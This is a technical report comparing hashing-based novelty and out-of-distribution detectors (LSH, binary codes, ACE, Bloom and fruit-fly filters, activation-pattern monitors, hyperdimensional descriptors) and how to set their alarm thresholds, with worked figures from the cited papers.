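A full lookup goes as follows:

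1. The detector hashes the new input with all L functions.
2. It collects the keys in the matching buckets.
3. It computes the true distance to each of these candidates and drops those further away than cr.
4. It returns one of the remaining keys, or nothing if none remains.

The detector flags an input as unfamiliar when the lookup returns no key. If some key lies within r of the input, the lookup very probably returns a key within cr, and if no key lies within cr, it returns nothing. When the nearest key is between r and cr away, either result counts as correct, and which one the detector gives depends on which hash functions were drawn. In the example, this range is wide, running from 20 to 60 degrees. A detector can narrow it by keeping the candidates' true distances and applying a stricter threshold to them.

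Because the detector measures the distance to every key it accepts, losing a neighbour in the search can cause a false alarm but not a missed novelty. The same is true of a score based on the k-th neighbour, since leaving keys out can raise the k-th smallest distance but never lower it. Lost neighbours hardly matter where normal data are dense, because if the search misses one of the ten nearest keys, the eleventh is almost as close. A rare but normal input lacks these extra close neighbours, so the extra false alarms will probably fall mostly on rare inputs.

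Engineers should also set the threshold with the same search that the detector will use. If they set it with exact distances and then switch to hashing, more than 5% of ID inputs will raise an alarm. If they set it with the hashed search, the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, but the missed neighbours raise the threshold, so some OOD inputs may fall below it and go undetected.

Repeating a lookup doesn't help, because once the engineers have drawn the hash functions, an input that misses its neighbour will miss it every time. Kapralov and colleagues show that someone who adapts each query to the earlier answers can find such inputs much faster than by chance. They also mention variants of LSH that never miss a near key but have a random running time. These might suit an overnight check of a dataset better than a robot with a deadline.

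### Storing codes instead of vectors

The distance check needs the original vectors, so the tables save time but increase memory use. At four bytes per entry, the example's 277 tables add 1.1 gigabytes to the 8 already needed.

A detector with limited memory can store only the hash bits for each key. With 64-bit codes, a million keys take up 8 megabytes instead of 8 gigabytes. The detector then uses the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two codes differ, in place of the angle. *Learning to Hash for Indexing Big Data* (2015) explains that this distance is quick to compute because a processor can compare all the bits at once with a bitwise operation. The codes of two vectors at an angle θ differ in 64·θ/π bits on average, or about 7 bits at 20 degrees and 21 bits at 60 degrees.

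But the actual number of differing bits varies by chance, and without the vectors there is nothing to check it against. With a threshold of 12 bits, which corresponds to 34 degrees, a key 20 degrees away correctly counts as near 98% of the time. A key 60 degrees away has only a 0.75% chance of falling within 12 bits, but in a store with a million such keys, about 7,500 will. The detector would then almost certainly pass a novel input as familiar, even if it used the thousandth-nearest key instead of the nearest. A larger store makes this error worse.

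Longer codes solve the problem with a moderate increase in memory. With 1,024 bits, the corresponding threshold is 192, and a key 60 degrees away almost never gets that close. A million such codes take 128 megabytes, still only 1/64 of the memory the vectors need.

Binary codes can also be stored in hash tables. Their LSH function is bit sampling, which reads one randomly chosen position. If two codes of d bits differ in r places, they agree at that position with probability 1 − r/d, so for 64-bit codes that differ in 6 places the probability is 0.906. As before, each of the L tables uses K of these functions, so its key consists of K sampled bits.

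*Learning Hash Codes via Hamming Distance Targets* (Loncaric, Liu and Weber, 2018) describes another method, multi-index hashing, which finds every stored code within r bits of the query's code. The index splits each code into r + 1 pieces. Two codes that differ in at most r bits must match exactly in at least one piece, so it is enough to look up each piece and check the results. For 64-bit codes and r = 3, there are four pieces of 16 bits and about 61 codes to check in a store of a million. For r = 12, as in the example above, there are 13 pieces of about 5 bits and more than 400,000 codes to check, which is hardly better than a scan. Multi-index hashing therefore works best when the codes of similar inputs differ in only a few bits, which is true of codes from random projections only if the inputs are nearly identical.

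In *Learning on Large Datasets Using Bit-String Trees*, Gupta (2023) gives up this completeness for speed. On a database of about 80 million samples, his tree-based index was between 4 and 296 times as fast as multi-index hashing, depending on the code length, at an average precision of 0.90. He measured how well it retrieved neighbours but not novelty detection.

### Length and Euclidean distance

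Signed projections do not depend on the length of a vector. Multiplying x by 10 also multiplies w·x by 10, so the sign stays the same. This discards nothing that the detector of Sun and colleagues uses, because it has already divided every vector by its length.

Ignoring the length of a feature vector is a problem when length carries information. Some detectors use length directly, including the one in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022). An input whose feature vector is unusually short but points in a familiar direction gets a familiar code, and adding bits to the code will not reveal the difference. Engineers could store the length separately and check it too.

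A system can instead use quantised projections, which approximate Euclidean distance. The hash function still projects the vector onto a random direction, but instead of keeping only the sign, it divides the line into intervals of equal width, with a random starting point, and records which interval contains the projection. If two projections are t apart and the intervals have width b, a boundary separates them with probability t/b, or always if t is larger than b. The gap t is random and grows in proportion to the distance between the vectors. With b = 4, two vectors hash to the same interval with a probability of about 0.80 at a distance of 1, 0.61 at 2 and 0.37 at 4.

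The width has to suit the scale of the features, because everything collides if it is far too large and nothing does if it is far too small. Signed projections have no width to set, so they are the simpler choice for normalised vectors.

### Learned hash functions

Random hyperplanes are chosen without regard to the data. Many of them may fail to separate any two keys, while others cut through a dense cluster. *Representation Learning for Efficient and Effective Similarity Search and Recommendation* (2021) points out that Hamming distance also counts every bit equally, although some bits distinguish inputs better than others. Learned hash functions replace the random hyperplanes with a network trained to give similar inputs similar codes.

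Loncaric and colleagues base their training on the collision probability derived above. If the network's outputs for two inputs are separated by an angle θ, each bit of their codes differs with probability θ/π, and the number of differing bits approximately follows a binomial distribution. Training raises the probability that similar inputs have codes within a small radius of each other, such as 2 bits, and lowers it for dissimilar inputs, which produces the kind of codes multi-index hashing needs.

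Loncaric and colleagues tested their method on retrieval, the task of finding other pictures of the same class. On a hundred ImageNet classes, with codes of 16 to 64 bits, mean average precision, which rewards correct results that appear early in the list, was 81.2% to 83.8% for their codes and 10.1% to 36.0% for LSH. The gap is probably real, but the exact figures are doubtful. In *LLC*, Kusupati, Wallingford and colleagues (2021) found an error in the widely copied evaluation code of HashNet, an earlier method, which gave a perfect score to a list with one correct result out of five but only 0.7 to a list with three. Loncaric and colleagues followed HashNet's procedure and took some of their comparison figures from its paper, so their table may contain the same error.

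Kusupati and colleagues compared learned bits with real-valued features of the same number of dimensions, using a corrected measure. With 10 dimensions, the bits scored 0.646 and the real-valued features 0.666. With 64 dimensions, the bits scored much lower than the real-valued features, at 0.677 against 0.779.

With learned codes, too, a faster search misses more of the true nearest neighbours. Loncaric and colleagues searched a million image descriptors of 128 numbers each, using the codes to pick candidates and then ranking the candidates by their distance to the query. When the search compared an average of 42,851 candidates per query, the true nearest neighbour was among the top 100 results for 90.1% of queries. When it compared an average of 4,105, the figure was 64.5%.

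Learned hash functions have a more basic problem in novelty detection. The guarantee for a random hash function holds for every pair of vectors, but a learned function is fitted to normal data, which by definition excludes OOD inputs. Training a network to give all dogs the same code does not ensure that an unfamiliar animal gets a different one.

*Effective and General Distance Computation for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2024) reports a similar problem in methods that speed up search by estimating distances. OOD queries significantly affected two of its three methods, which train a small linear model on sample queries. Retraining with about 100 OOD queries largely fixed this. The third method, which computes an error bound for each query without such a model, was less sensitive. A novelty detector can't wait to collect OOD queries as a search engine can, because it has to work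 on the first one.

Kusupati and colleagues did use learned codes to detect OOD images. They trained ResNet-50 to give each ImageNet class its own 20-bit code and to give every image the code of its class. Their store therefore holds just 1,000 codes, or 2.5 kilobytes. There are about a million possible 20-bit codes, so nearly all of them remain unassigned, and the detector flags any image whose code doesn't exactly match that of a class. (The paper's introduction describes a looser rule that tolerates a difference of one bit.)

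Kusupati and colleagues tested this on pictures from 750 other classes and on pictures of places, and compared it with a threshold on the classifier's confidence. The codes did about as well without any out-of-distribution examples, whereas the confidence method needed about 3,000 to tune its threshold. But exact matching also rejects some normal images. Assigning each normal image to the nearest code gave the right class for 74.57% of them, while requiring an exact match gave the right class for 68.82%. The 5.75% that were classified correctly only by the nearest code match no code exactly, so the detector must flag at least these, and at most 31.18% of all normal images. They did not compare the codes with a search over real-valued features.

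### Hashed and exact detectors compared

Few published measurements compare exact and hashed search on the same OOD task. *Hashing for Structure-based Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses LSH to avoid computing distances and claims state-of-the-art results with less computation, but its task is to find points that don't fit a geometric pattern, such as a line or a surface.

In their thinning experiment, Sun and colleagues found that 1% of the keys worked nearly as well as all of them. This is some indirect evidence that a search that misses a few per cent of the keys should do little harm on average. The comparison is imperfect because they reduced k in proportion to the number of keys, and because hashing does not miss keys at random.

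*Towards Discovery and Attribution of Open-world GAN Generated Images* (2021) offers a more direct comparison. Its method sorts computer-generated pictures by the program that made them, and one step decides whether a picture comes from one of 12 known sources or one of 8 new ones. This step uses a winner-take-all hash, which shuffles the features, takes the first few, and records the position of the largest. If the first three features after shuffling are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the hash records the first position. Many different shuffles give a list of positions, and the distance between two pictures is the number of places where their lists differ. Like the signed projection, this hash ignores the length of the feature vector.

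In the first round, replacing cosine distance with the hash raised accuracy on known sources from 86.02% to 91.74% but lowered it on new sources from 93.26% to 89.35%. Overall accuracy rose from 89.33% to 90.65%. The hash also had higher overall accuracy in the next three rounds, each of which followed further training of the network. In the last round, it was also slightly more accurate on new sources, at 99.12% compared with 99.10% for cosine distance.

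Hashing evidently did not ruin the signal here, but it is less clear whether hashing improved it. A higher threshold would also produce fewer false alarms and more missed novelties, and the comparison includes no threshold-independent measure such as AUROC. It also compares two ways of measuring distance, not a scan with a bucket lookup, so it doesn't show how many false alarms occur because a search fails to find neighbours.

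The same paper reports tests of its hashed detector on ordinary photographs, with a network trained on CIFAR-100. The detector's FPR95 ranged from 17.3% to 32.1% on five collections of OOD images, compared with 18.6% to 64.9% for ODIN, the confidence-based method. ODIN did better on only one collection, a set of cropped scenes, where it missed 18.6% of the images and the hashed detector missed 32.1%.

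## Detectors that store counts or bit patterns instead of vectors

Most of the detectors described so far keep a vector or a code for every normal input, so their stores grow with the data. Engineers can save more memory by keeping only a summary of the inputs. Some summaries fit in a processor's cache, a few megabytes of memory that the processor can read several times faster than main memory. But without the individual inputs, the detector can't check whether a match is genuine.

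### Counting collisions with ACE

Luo and Shrivastava designed ACE for streams such as network traffic, where inputs arrive too fast for a search. It uses the same K-bit hash values as an LSH index, but it replaces each table of keys with an array of 2^K counters. With their settings of K = 15 and L = 50 arrays, each array has 32,768 counters. At two bytes per counter, the arrays take 3.3 megabytes in total, however many inputs ACE has counted.

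In the counting phase, ACE handles each normal input x once:

1. It computes the hash values H₁(x), ..., H_L(x).
2. In each array j, it adds 1 to the counter at position H_j(x).
3. It discards x.

In the query phase, it does the following for a new input q:

1. It computes the hash values of q with the same functions.
2. It reads the counter at position H_j(q) in each array j.
3. It averages the L counters, which gives the score S(q).
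4. It raises an alarm if S(q) is at or below μ − α, where μ is the mean score of the stored data and α is a margin that the engineers choose.

A high score here means that the input is familiar, so the novelty score is −S(q).

The average counter estimates how much normal data lies near q. As in an LSH index, q and a stored point x share a hash value with probability p(q, x)^K, where p(q, x) = 1 − θ/π. The counter that ACE reads is the number of stored points that share q's hash value, so its expected value is the sum of these probabilities. This holds even if the collisions are correlated, because expectations always add up. Every array has the same expected value, and therefore so does the average:

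E[S(q)] = Σ p(q, x)^K, summed over all stored points x.

With K = 15, a stored point adds 1 to the score if it is identical to q, but on average 0.171 if it is 20 degrees from q and 0.00003 if it is 90 degrees away. The score is therefore a weighted count of the stored points, with much more weight on near points than on distant ones.

Using more arrays reduces the noise in this estimate. Luo and Shrivastava argue that most pairs of collisions in real data are negatively correlated, which would make the estimate more precise than if collisions were independent. This is doubtful, because stored points near q tend to collide with it together. Suppose 1,000 stored points are each 20 degrees from q, in unrelated directions. In a space with many dimensions, they are then about 28 degrees from one another. If collisions were independent, the average of 50 counters would have a standard deviation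 of 1.7 around its expected value of 171, but the actual standard deviation is about 17. Even so, in Luo and Shrivastava's tests on 50 queries from each of three datasets, ACE was more accurate than an estimate from a random sample of L stored points.

### Density and nearest distance

ACE measures density, which can rank inputs differently from the distance to the nearest key. Suppose the store has counted 10,000 points. One query is 20 degrees from 1,000 of them and 90 degrees from the rest. Another coincides with a single point and is 90 degrees from all the others, so it is closer to its nearest key but has far fewer points nearby.

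| | Query near 1,000 points | Query on one isolated point |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest key | 0.35 | 0 |
| Distance to the tenth-nearest key | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| Expected ACE score | 171 | 1.3 |

The query on the isolated point is the more familiar of the two by nearest distance but far less familiar by density. Ranking the queries by distance to their tenth-nearest key gives the same order as ACE, so a nearest-neighbour detector with a larger k also takes some account of density. Both ACE and a large k give isolated points little weight, which helps when those points are corrupted recordings but causes false alarms when they are rare but normal inputs.

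ACE also gives higher scores to inputs in larger clusters, which can make its alarm rule unreliable. Suppose ACE has counted 9,000 pictures of highways and 1,000 of tunnels, with 20 degrees between any two pictures of the same kind and 90 degrees between pictures of different kinds. The expected scores are about 1,539 for the highway pictures and 172 for the tunnel pictures, with a mean of 1,402 and a standard deviation of 410. Luo and Shrivastava set α to one standard deviation in their experiments, which here puts the threshold at 992, so ACE flags every tunnel picture. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 10 gives both kinds of picture the same score.

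The same rule can also prevent ACE from ever raising an alarm. If the 9,000 distant points in the first example are all isolated from one another, the stored scores have a mean of about 9 and a standard deviation of about 24. The threshold is then about −15, and a count can't be negative. Choosing a threshold that lets 95% of normal inputs pass avoids this problem, but in the highway example, all the false alarms would still fall on the tunnels.

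### Adding and removing inputs

ACE can update its store while in use. Suppose a new input x falls on a counter that stands at A_j in array j. Adding x raises the scores of A_j stored points by 1/L each, and x itself contributes (A_j + 1)/L. The new mean is therefore

μ′ = [nμ + Σ (2A_j + 1)/L] / (n + 1), summed over the L arrays,

where n is the number of points stored before. ACE can compute this without any of the old data. Luo and Shrivastava give no such formula for the standard deviation, so a system that uses their experimental alarm rule on a changing stream has to estimate it some other way.

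To remove an input, ACE subtracts 1 from each of the input's counters. This requires either the input itself or a record of its hash values, which take 94 bytes per input. A system that should remember only the latest million inputs would need a 94-megabyte log of hash values, which is far larger than the counters. The counters do not show which inputs raised them, so without a log ACE can't undo the effect of inputs added by an attacker.

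Luo and Shrivastava also see a privacy advantage in ACE because it stores no original data. They suggest, but did not test, adding random noise to the projections before taking their signs, which would limit how much the counts could reveal about any one record.

### ACE's speed and accuracy

Luo and Shrivastava compared ACE with 11 other detectors on three labelled datasets. Shuttle contains 34,987 records of radiator positions in a space shuttle, ALOI contains color features from 50,000 pictures of small objects, and KDD-Cup99 HTTP contains 596,853 records of simulated web traffic. Between 0.2% and 3% of the records are anomalies. The baselines include nearest neighbours and the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Each detector scored every point in a dataset against the whole dataset, including the anomalies, and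 flagged those more than one standard deviation from the mean.

ACE took 0.81, 1.26 and 23.33 seconds on the three datasets. The fastest baseline took 14, 44 and 61 times as long. ACE ran in C++ and ten of the baselines ran in Java, which may explain part of the gap, although Luo and Shrivastava expect the effect to be small.

Its accuracy was less impressive. The published counts give these error rates:

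| Dataset | Error | ACE | Nearest neighbour | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | Missed anomalies | 68.9% | 43.9% | 56.7% |
| Shuttle | False alarms | 19.0% | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| ALOI | Missed anomalies | 77.5% | 70.4% | 65.6% |
| ALOI | False alarms | 14.2% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| KDD-Cup99 HTTP | Missed anomalies | 61.5% | 65.4% | 50.4% |
| KDD-Cup99 HTTP | False alarms | 3.7% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

ACE had more false alarms than the other two detectors on every dataset, and it missed fewer anomalies than nearest neighbours only on the web traffic. On ALOI it flagged 14% of all points and found 23% of the anomalies, which is only modestly better than flagging points at random. Luo and Shrivastava suggest that a slower detector could filter out the false alarms. On the web traffic, that second detector would have to examine 22,160 alarms to find 406 real anomalies.

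These datasets have at most 36 features per record. For the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, ACE needs about 1.5 million multiplications per input, less than a thousandth of the number needed to scan a million keys. But it must also store its 750 random hyperplanes or regenerate them for every input. Stored at eight bytes per number, the hyperplanes take 12.3 megabytes, almost four times as much memory as the counters.

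### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter uses even less memory than an array of counters because it records only whether an item has occurred. Web crawlers, for example, can use one to avoid indexing the same page twice. *A neural data structure for novelty detection* (Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which all m bits start at 1. To store an item, k hash functions each pick one of the m positions, and the filter sets the bits there to 0. If any of a later item's bits is still 1, that item is certainly new. If they are all 0, it has probably occurred before.

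The answer is only probable because other items may have cleared the same bits. In their example, "zinfandel" clears bits 1, 8 and 12, and "pinot noir" clears bits 3, 6 and 14. The hash functions send "chardonnay" to bits 1, 3 and 6, which are all already cleared, so the filter treats it as familiar even though it was never stored.

Such a missed novelty becomes more likely as the filter fills up. After n items, a given bit is still 1 with probability of about e^(−kn/m), so the filter passes a new item as familiar with probability of about

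(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

A Bloom filter with seven hash functions and ten bits per stored item, a typical size according to Dasgupta and colleagues, mistakes 0.8% of new items for stored ones. It takes 1.25 megabytes to store a million items, and it never flags an exact repeat as new.

But exact repeats are rare outside databases. Ordinary hash functions map even nearly identical inputs to unrelated positions, so an ordinary Bloom filter would flag almost every new picture, including pictures of familiar things. Earlier researchers had solved part of this problem by using locality-sensitive hash functions instead.

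### The fruit fly's version

Dasgupta and colleagues propose that the fruit fly recognises new smells with a kind of Bloom filter. Fifty types of receptor neuron in the fly's nose respond to a smell. About 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells each add up the signals from about six of these types, which appear to be chosen at random. Another neuron then silences all but the most active 5% of Kenyon cells. The remaining 100 or so form the smell's code, and similar smells activate overlapping sets of cells. An output neuron connected to 350 of the Kenyon cells responds strongly to new smells and weakly to familiar ones, as Hattori and colleagues found in 2017.

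As an algorithm, the circuit works like this:

1. Each of m units adds up a few randomly chosen features of the input.
2. The k units with the highest sums become active, and the others stay off. This is known as a winner-take-all code.
3. The novelty score is the average weight of the active units. All weights start at 1.
4. The filter then multiplies the weight of each active unit by a factor δ, which is less than 1, and adds a small amount ε to the weight of every other unit.

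If both δ and ε are 0, the weights are bits, as in an ordinary filter. The score is still graded. For example, an input with three active units, two of which were never active before, scores 0.67. If ε is above 0, the filter gradually forgets. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* (2022) explains that it forgets because the smells represented by inactive units have become slightly more novel.

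Suppose δ is 0.2 and ε is 0.01. The first exposure to a smell lowers its score from 1 to 0.2, and its weights need 80 more inputs to recover if none of those inputs activates the same units. In a busy stream, some usually will. If each input activates a random 5% of the units, a weight w changes on average by 0.95ε − 0.05(1 − δ)w per input, so it settles around 19ε/(1 − δ), or 0.24 here. A completely unfamiliar smell then scores about 0.24 instead of 1, and the same smell repeated immediately scores about 0.05. The difference is still detectable, but engineers should set the threshold on a filter that has been running for a while. Without forgetting, every weight would eventually reach 0 and every smell would look familiar.

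Dasgupta and colleagues first tested the idea on recordings from flies that had smelled one odour and then another. The response to the second odour had a correlation of 0.91 with the distance between the two odours' receptor signals, and −0.94 with the overlap between their simulated Kenyon cells. Both results support the claim that novelty depends on similarity. They are weaker evidence for the particular code, because plain distance predicted the response almost as well as overlap did and there were few odour pairs.

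They then compared the fly's filter with an earlier locality-sensitive filter and an ordinary one on five datasets, using 30 bits per stored item and between 5 and 50 hash positions. They measured how well each filter's score for a new item correlated with the item's true distance to the nearest stored item. On 5,000 image descriptors, the correlation was 0.535 for the fly's filter, 0.345 for the earlier one and 0.002 for the ordinary one. The correlations for the fly's filter and the earlier one were 0.657 and 0.537 on fly odours, and 0.508 and 0.404 on the responses of monkey neurons to faces. On handwritten digits and random data, the fly's filter did at least as well as the others.

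These correlations are moderate. At 0.535, the score accounts for only about 29% of the variation in true distance. The new items also came from the same datasets as the stored ones, so the tests do not measure how well the filter separates ID from OOD inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues report that the version with forgetting also works well, based on tests in the paper's supplement. But they had to propose their own measure of success for those tests, because biologists know little about how the fly combines similarity with elapsed time.

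The fly's filter also takes more computation than an ordinary Bloom filter, which computes only k hash values per input. The fly's filter has to compute all m sums to find the k highest. For a million stored items, that is 30 million sums, or about 180 million additions per input even with only six features in each sum. The filter also has to record which features each unit adds, which takes memory beyond the 30 bits per item. The design therefore suits small stores better than large ones.

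*A neural theory for counting memories* (2022) later extended the circuit from detecting novelty to counting exposures. In one version of the model, the response to a smell is about e^(−r) after r exposures, so three exposures lower it to about 0.05. Under certain conditions, the count read from the response is very likely to be correct or one too high.

### Monitors of neuron activation patterns

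The bits can also come from a classifier's own neurons. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so each neuron is either off (0) or on (1). Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record these states in a layer near the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features. If four neurons output 0, 1.3, 0.2 and 0, the pattern is 0110.

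Each bit shows which side of a hyperplane the previous layer's output lies on, as in a signed random projection. But these hyperplanes are learned, so the collision formula for random hyperplanes does not apply. The pattern also does not record how strongly each neuron responds.

Cheng and colleagues build and use the monitor as follows:

1. They run the training images through the finished network and keep those it classifies correctly.
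2. For each class, they store the set of patterns that its images produce.
3. They widen the set by adding every pattern that differs from a stored one in a single bit. They repeat this γ times, so the final set contains all patterns within a Hamming distance of γ.
4. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor looks for the image's pattern in that class's set and raises an alarm if it is missing.

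The detector stores each set of bit patterns in a graph called a binary decision diagram. To look up a pattern, a program starts at the top of the graph, checks one bit at each step, and follows the matching branch until it reaches a yes or a no, which indicates whether the pattern is in the set. Patterns that end in the same way can share branches, which saves memory. A lookup takes at most one step per monitored neuron, no matter how many patterns the diagram contains.

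The diagram also makes widening easy, because the software can mark a bit as irrelevant. From the pattern 001, it produces –01, 0–1 and 00–, where the dash stands for either value. Together these cover 001 and its three neighbours at distance 1. In a layer of 40 neurons, a single pattern has 820 others within two bits, so listing them separately would quickly become impractical.

The practical limit is about 200 monitored neurons. In larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons with the greatest influence on the class's output, as measured by the gradient. In the last layer before the output, the gradient is usually just the weight connecting the neuron to the class. Ignoring the other neurons could make novel inputs harder to detect, since a neuron that matters little for recognising stop signs may still react to something else.

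Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on two image tasks. The first was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with all 40 neurons of one layer monitored. The network misclassified 1.19% of the test images. For 10,000 images, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Radius γ | Images flagged | Misclassified images among them | Share of all 119 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
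| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

With a larger radius, flagged images are more likely to be misclassified, but the monitor misses more errors. With γ = 2, almost a third of the flagged images were misclassified, and the monitor missed 100 of the 119 errors.

For the second task, classifying German traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues built a monitor only for the stop sign, using a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. With γ = 0, it flagged 32.92% of the images, and 10.13% of those were misclassified. With γ = 3, it flagged 4.58%, of which 54.54% were misclassified. The published percentages all fit a test of 240 images. If that was the size, the last figure comes from 6 errors among 11 flagged images, which is too few to establish a reliable rate.

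Both tests used only ID images, so they measure how well the monitor finds mistakes rather than OOD inputs. Every flagged image therefore counts as a false alarm in the sense used in this report. On the digits, the false-alarm rate was 7.66% with γ = 0 and 0.6% with γ = 2.

An alarm from the monitor guarantees that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a pattern within γ bits of the new image's pattern. Cheng and colleagues argue that this guarantee makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector. The monitor can still miss novel inputs, since an OOD image may produce a stored pattern.

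*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a later method by Olber and colleagues that stores the patterns in ordinary arrays and compares them in parallel on a graphics processor. This avoids the decision diagram and its limit on the number of neurons, but the detector again has to compare each input with every stored pattern. Another extension, which Cheng presented in 2021 as provably robust monitoring, uses two bits per neuron to distinguish four ranges of activity. This makes Hamming distance harder to interpret, because two neighbouring ranges may differ in both bits.

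The same tutorial covers box monitors, which store only the lowest and highest value of each neuron in the training data, plus a small margin. They raise an alarm when any neuron leaves its range. Because they check each neuron separately, they miss unusual combinations. If two neurons are each sometimes active in normal data but never at the same time, a box monitor won't flag an input that activates both. A monitor that stores on-off patterns can catch such an input if γ is small. Some researchers reduce the problem by grouping the training data into clusters and storing a separate box for each cluster.

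### Winner-take-all hashes and class descriptors

Some designs summarise the normal data class by class. The detector for computer-generated pictures in *Towards Discovery and Attribution of Open-world GAN Generated Images* uses the winner-take-all hash described earlier. It compares two features at a time, so each of its 2,048 hash values takes one bit. This hash picks a winner in each small group, whereas the fly's code selects the strongest units in the whole layer.

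To score a picture, the detector computes the average Hamming distance between its code and the codes of all stored pictures in a class. Each class has its own threshold, a high percentile of the distances between its own pictures. The detector flags a picture as OOD if its average distance exceeds the threshold for every class. In the main experiment, it flagged 99.87% of pictures from new sources and recognised 86.97% of those from known sources. The researchers chose a strict threshold because later steps in their method could not correct a missed novelty.

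The codes save little memory here. Each code takes 256 bytes, while the feature vector takes 512 bytes for its 128 four-byte numbers. Storing 2,048 counts per class instead of the individual codes would save more without changing the score, because the average Hamming distance to a class depends only on how many of its codes have a 1 in each position. But like the class means of the Mahalanobis detector, these averages work poorly for a class that consists of two distinct groups of pictures.

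*Hyperdimensional Feature Fusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) summarises each class as one vector with 10,000 dimensions. The method takes features from 76 places in the network, because different layers respond to different kinds of novelty. Random matrices project each set of features into 10,000 dimensions without changing the angles between vectors from the same layer. The method adds the projected vectors to get a descriptor of the image, then adds the descriptors of all training images in a class to get the class vector.

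Vectors from different layers barely interfere with one another when added, because two random vectors in 10,000 dimensions are almost always within 5 degrees of perpendicular. The novelty score is the angle between the image's descriptor and the nearest class descriptor. At four bytes per number, the descriptors for ten classes take 400 kilobytes, while the projection matrix for a single layer with 640 channels takes about 26 megabytes.

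With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the method had an average AUROC of 96.2% over 11 OOD collections, compared with 93.7% for MSP. The network needed six seconds for 10,000 images, and the method added about one more. A related method that compares correlations between features did slightly better, at 97.6%, but took 31.4 seconds. Wilson and colleagues' method did worse on near-OOD images. When the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, its AUROC was only 75.4%, well below the 87.8% of MSP. It rose to 90.7% on a network trained with another group's method, which keeps the classes at right angles to each other, so the encoder again made a large difference.

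### What each design keeps

The ability to forget matters when normal conditions change, because otherwise the detector keeps treating outdated inputs as familiar. In this table, a true distance is the distance between the new input's feature vector and that of a single stored input.

| Design | What it stores | Does it check true distances? | Can it forget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Arrays of counters | No, it estimates density from collisions | Yes, if the old input or its hash values are available |
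| Ordinary Bloom filter | One array of bits | No, it detects only exact repeats | No, because restoring a bit could erase other items |
| Fruit-fly filter | One weight per unit | No, it uses the overlap between codes | Yes, gradually and without a log |
| Activation-pattern monitor | A set of on-off patterns for each class | No, it checks Hamming distance up to γ | Only by rebuilding the set from the remaining data |
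| Winner-take-all hash | One code per stored picture | No, it averages Hamming distances over a class | Yes, by deleting codes |
| Hyperdimensional descriptors | One long vector per class | No, it measures the angle to a class summary | Yes, by subtracting an old image's descriptor, if available |

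## From a score to an alarm, and from alarms to evidence of shift

Engineers usually set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass. They should set it using held-out ID inputs that were not used to train the encoder or fill the store.

A threshold set using stored inputs will be too low, because those inputs are closer to the stored keys than new inputs are. If each one can match its own key, every nearest-key distance is 0, so the threshold is 0 and the detector flags every input that isn't an exact copy of a stored one. Sinha and colleagues avoided this by leaving each input out of the store while scoring it. Even then, an encoder tends to cluster its own training images more tightly than new images of the same kind, and a video frame can still match the frames just before and after it. A threshold that appears to give 5% false alarms will therefore probably give more.

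### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector receives a million inputs, of which one in a thousand is OOD. Its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and flags 61.5% of OOD inputs, about the same share as the best nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues flagged on ImageNet. The detector then flags 615 of the 1,000 OOD inputs, but also 49,950 of the 999,000 ID inputs, so only about 1.2% of its alarms are real.

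A stricter threshold improves this share but misses more OOD inputs. How many more depends on the shape of the score distributions. The table assumes that ID and OOD scores follow two normal curves of equal width, placed so that the first row matches the example.

| ID inputs passed | False alarms | OOD inputs caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49,950 | 615 | 1.2% |
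| 99% | 9,990 | 349 | 3.4% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 124 | 11% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 37 | 27% |

Even in the last row, almost three quarters of the alarms are false, and the detector misses 963 of the 1,000 OOD inputs. Real scores rarely follow normal curves that far into the tails, so the lower rows are only a rough guide. FPR95 and AUROC don't show how many alarms will be false, because neither depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Whether 1.2% is acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. It can be acceptable if a second program checks the 50,000 alarms with little computation, but not if a car has to brake for each one.

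### Conformal p-values

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain how to set a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. The engineers hold out n normal inputs for calibration and compute their novelty scores. For a new input with score s, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

If 12 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013. The detector raises an alarm if p is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate. With these 999 scores and α = 5%, it raises an alarm when the new score exceeds the 50th-highest calibration score.

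The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely. The proof is short:

1. Put the new score in a list with the n calibration scores. The number of scores in the list that are at least as high as the new one, counting itself, is p(n + 1).
2. An alarm therefore requires this number to be at most α(n + 1). At most α(n + 1) of the scores in the list can meet this condition.
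3. Under exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 scores. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most α(n + 1)/(n + 1) = α.

The proof does not depend on the encoder or the distance. Even with a useless encoder, the bound on false alarms holds, but the detector catches few OOD inputs. The proof fails if the detector is calibrated on stored inputs, because their scores are not interchangeable with the score of a new one. With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 of them.

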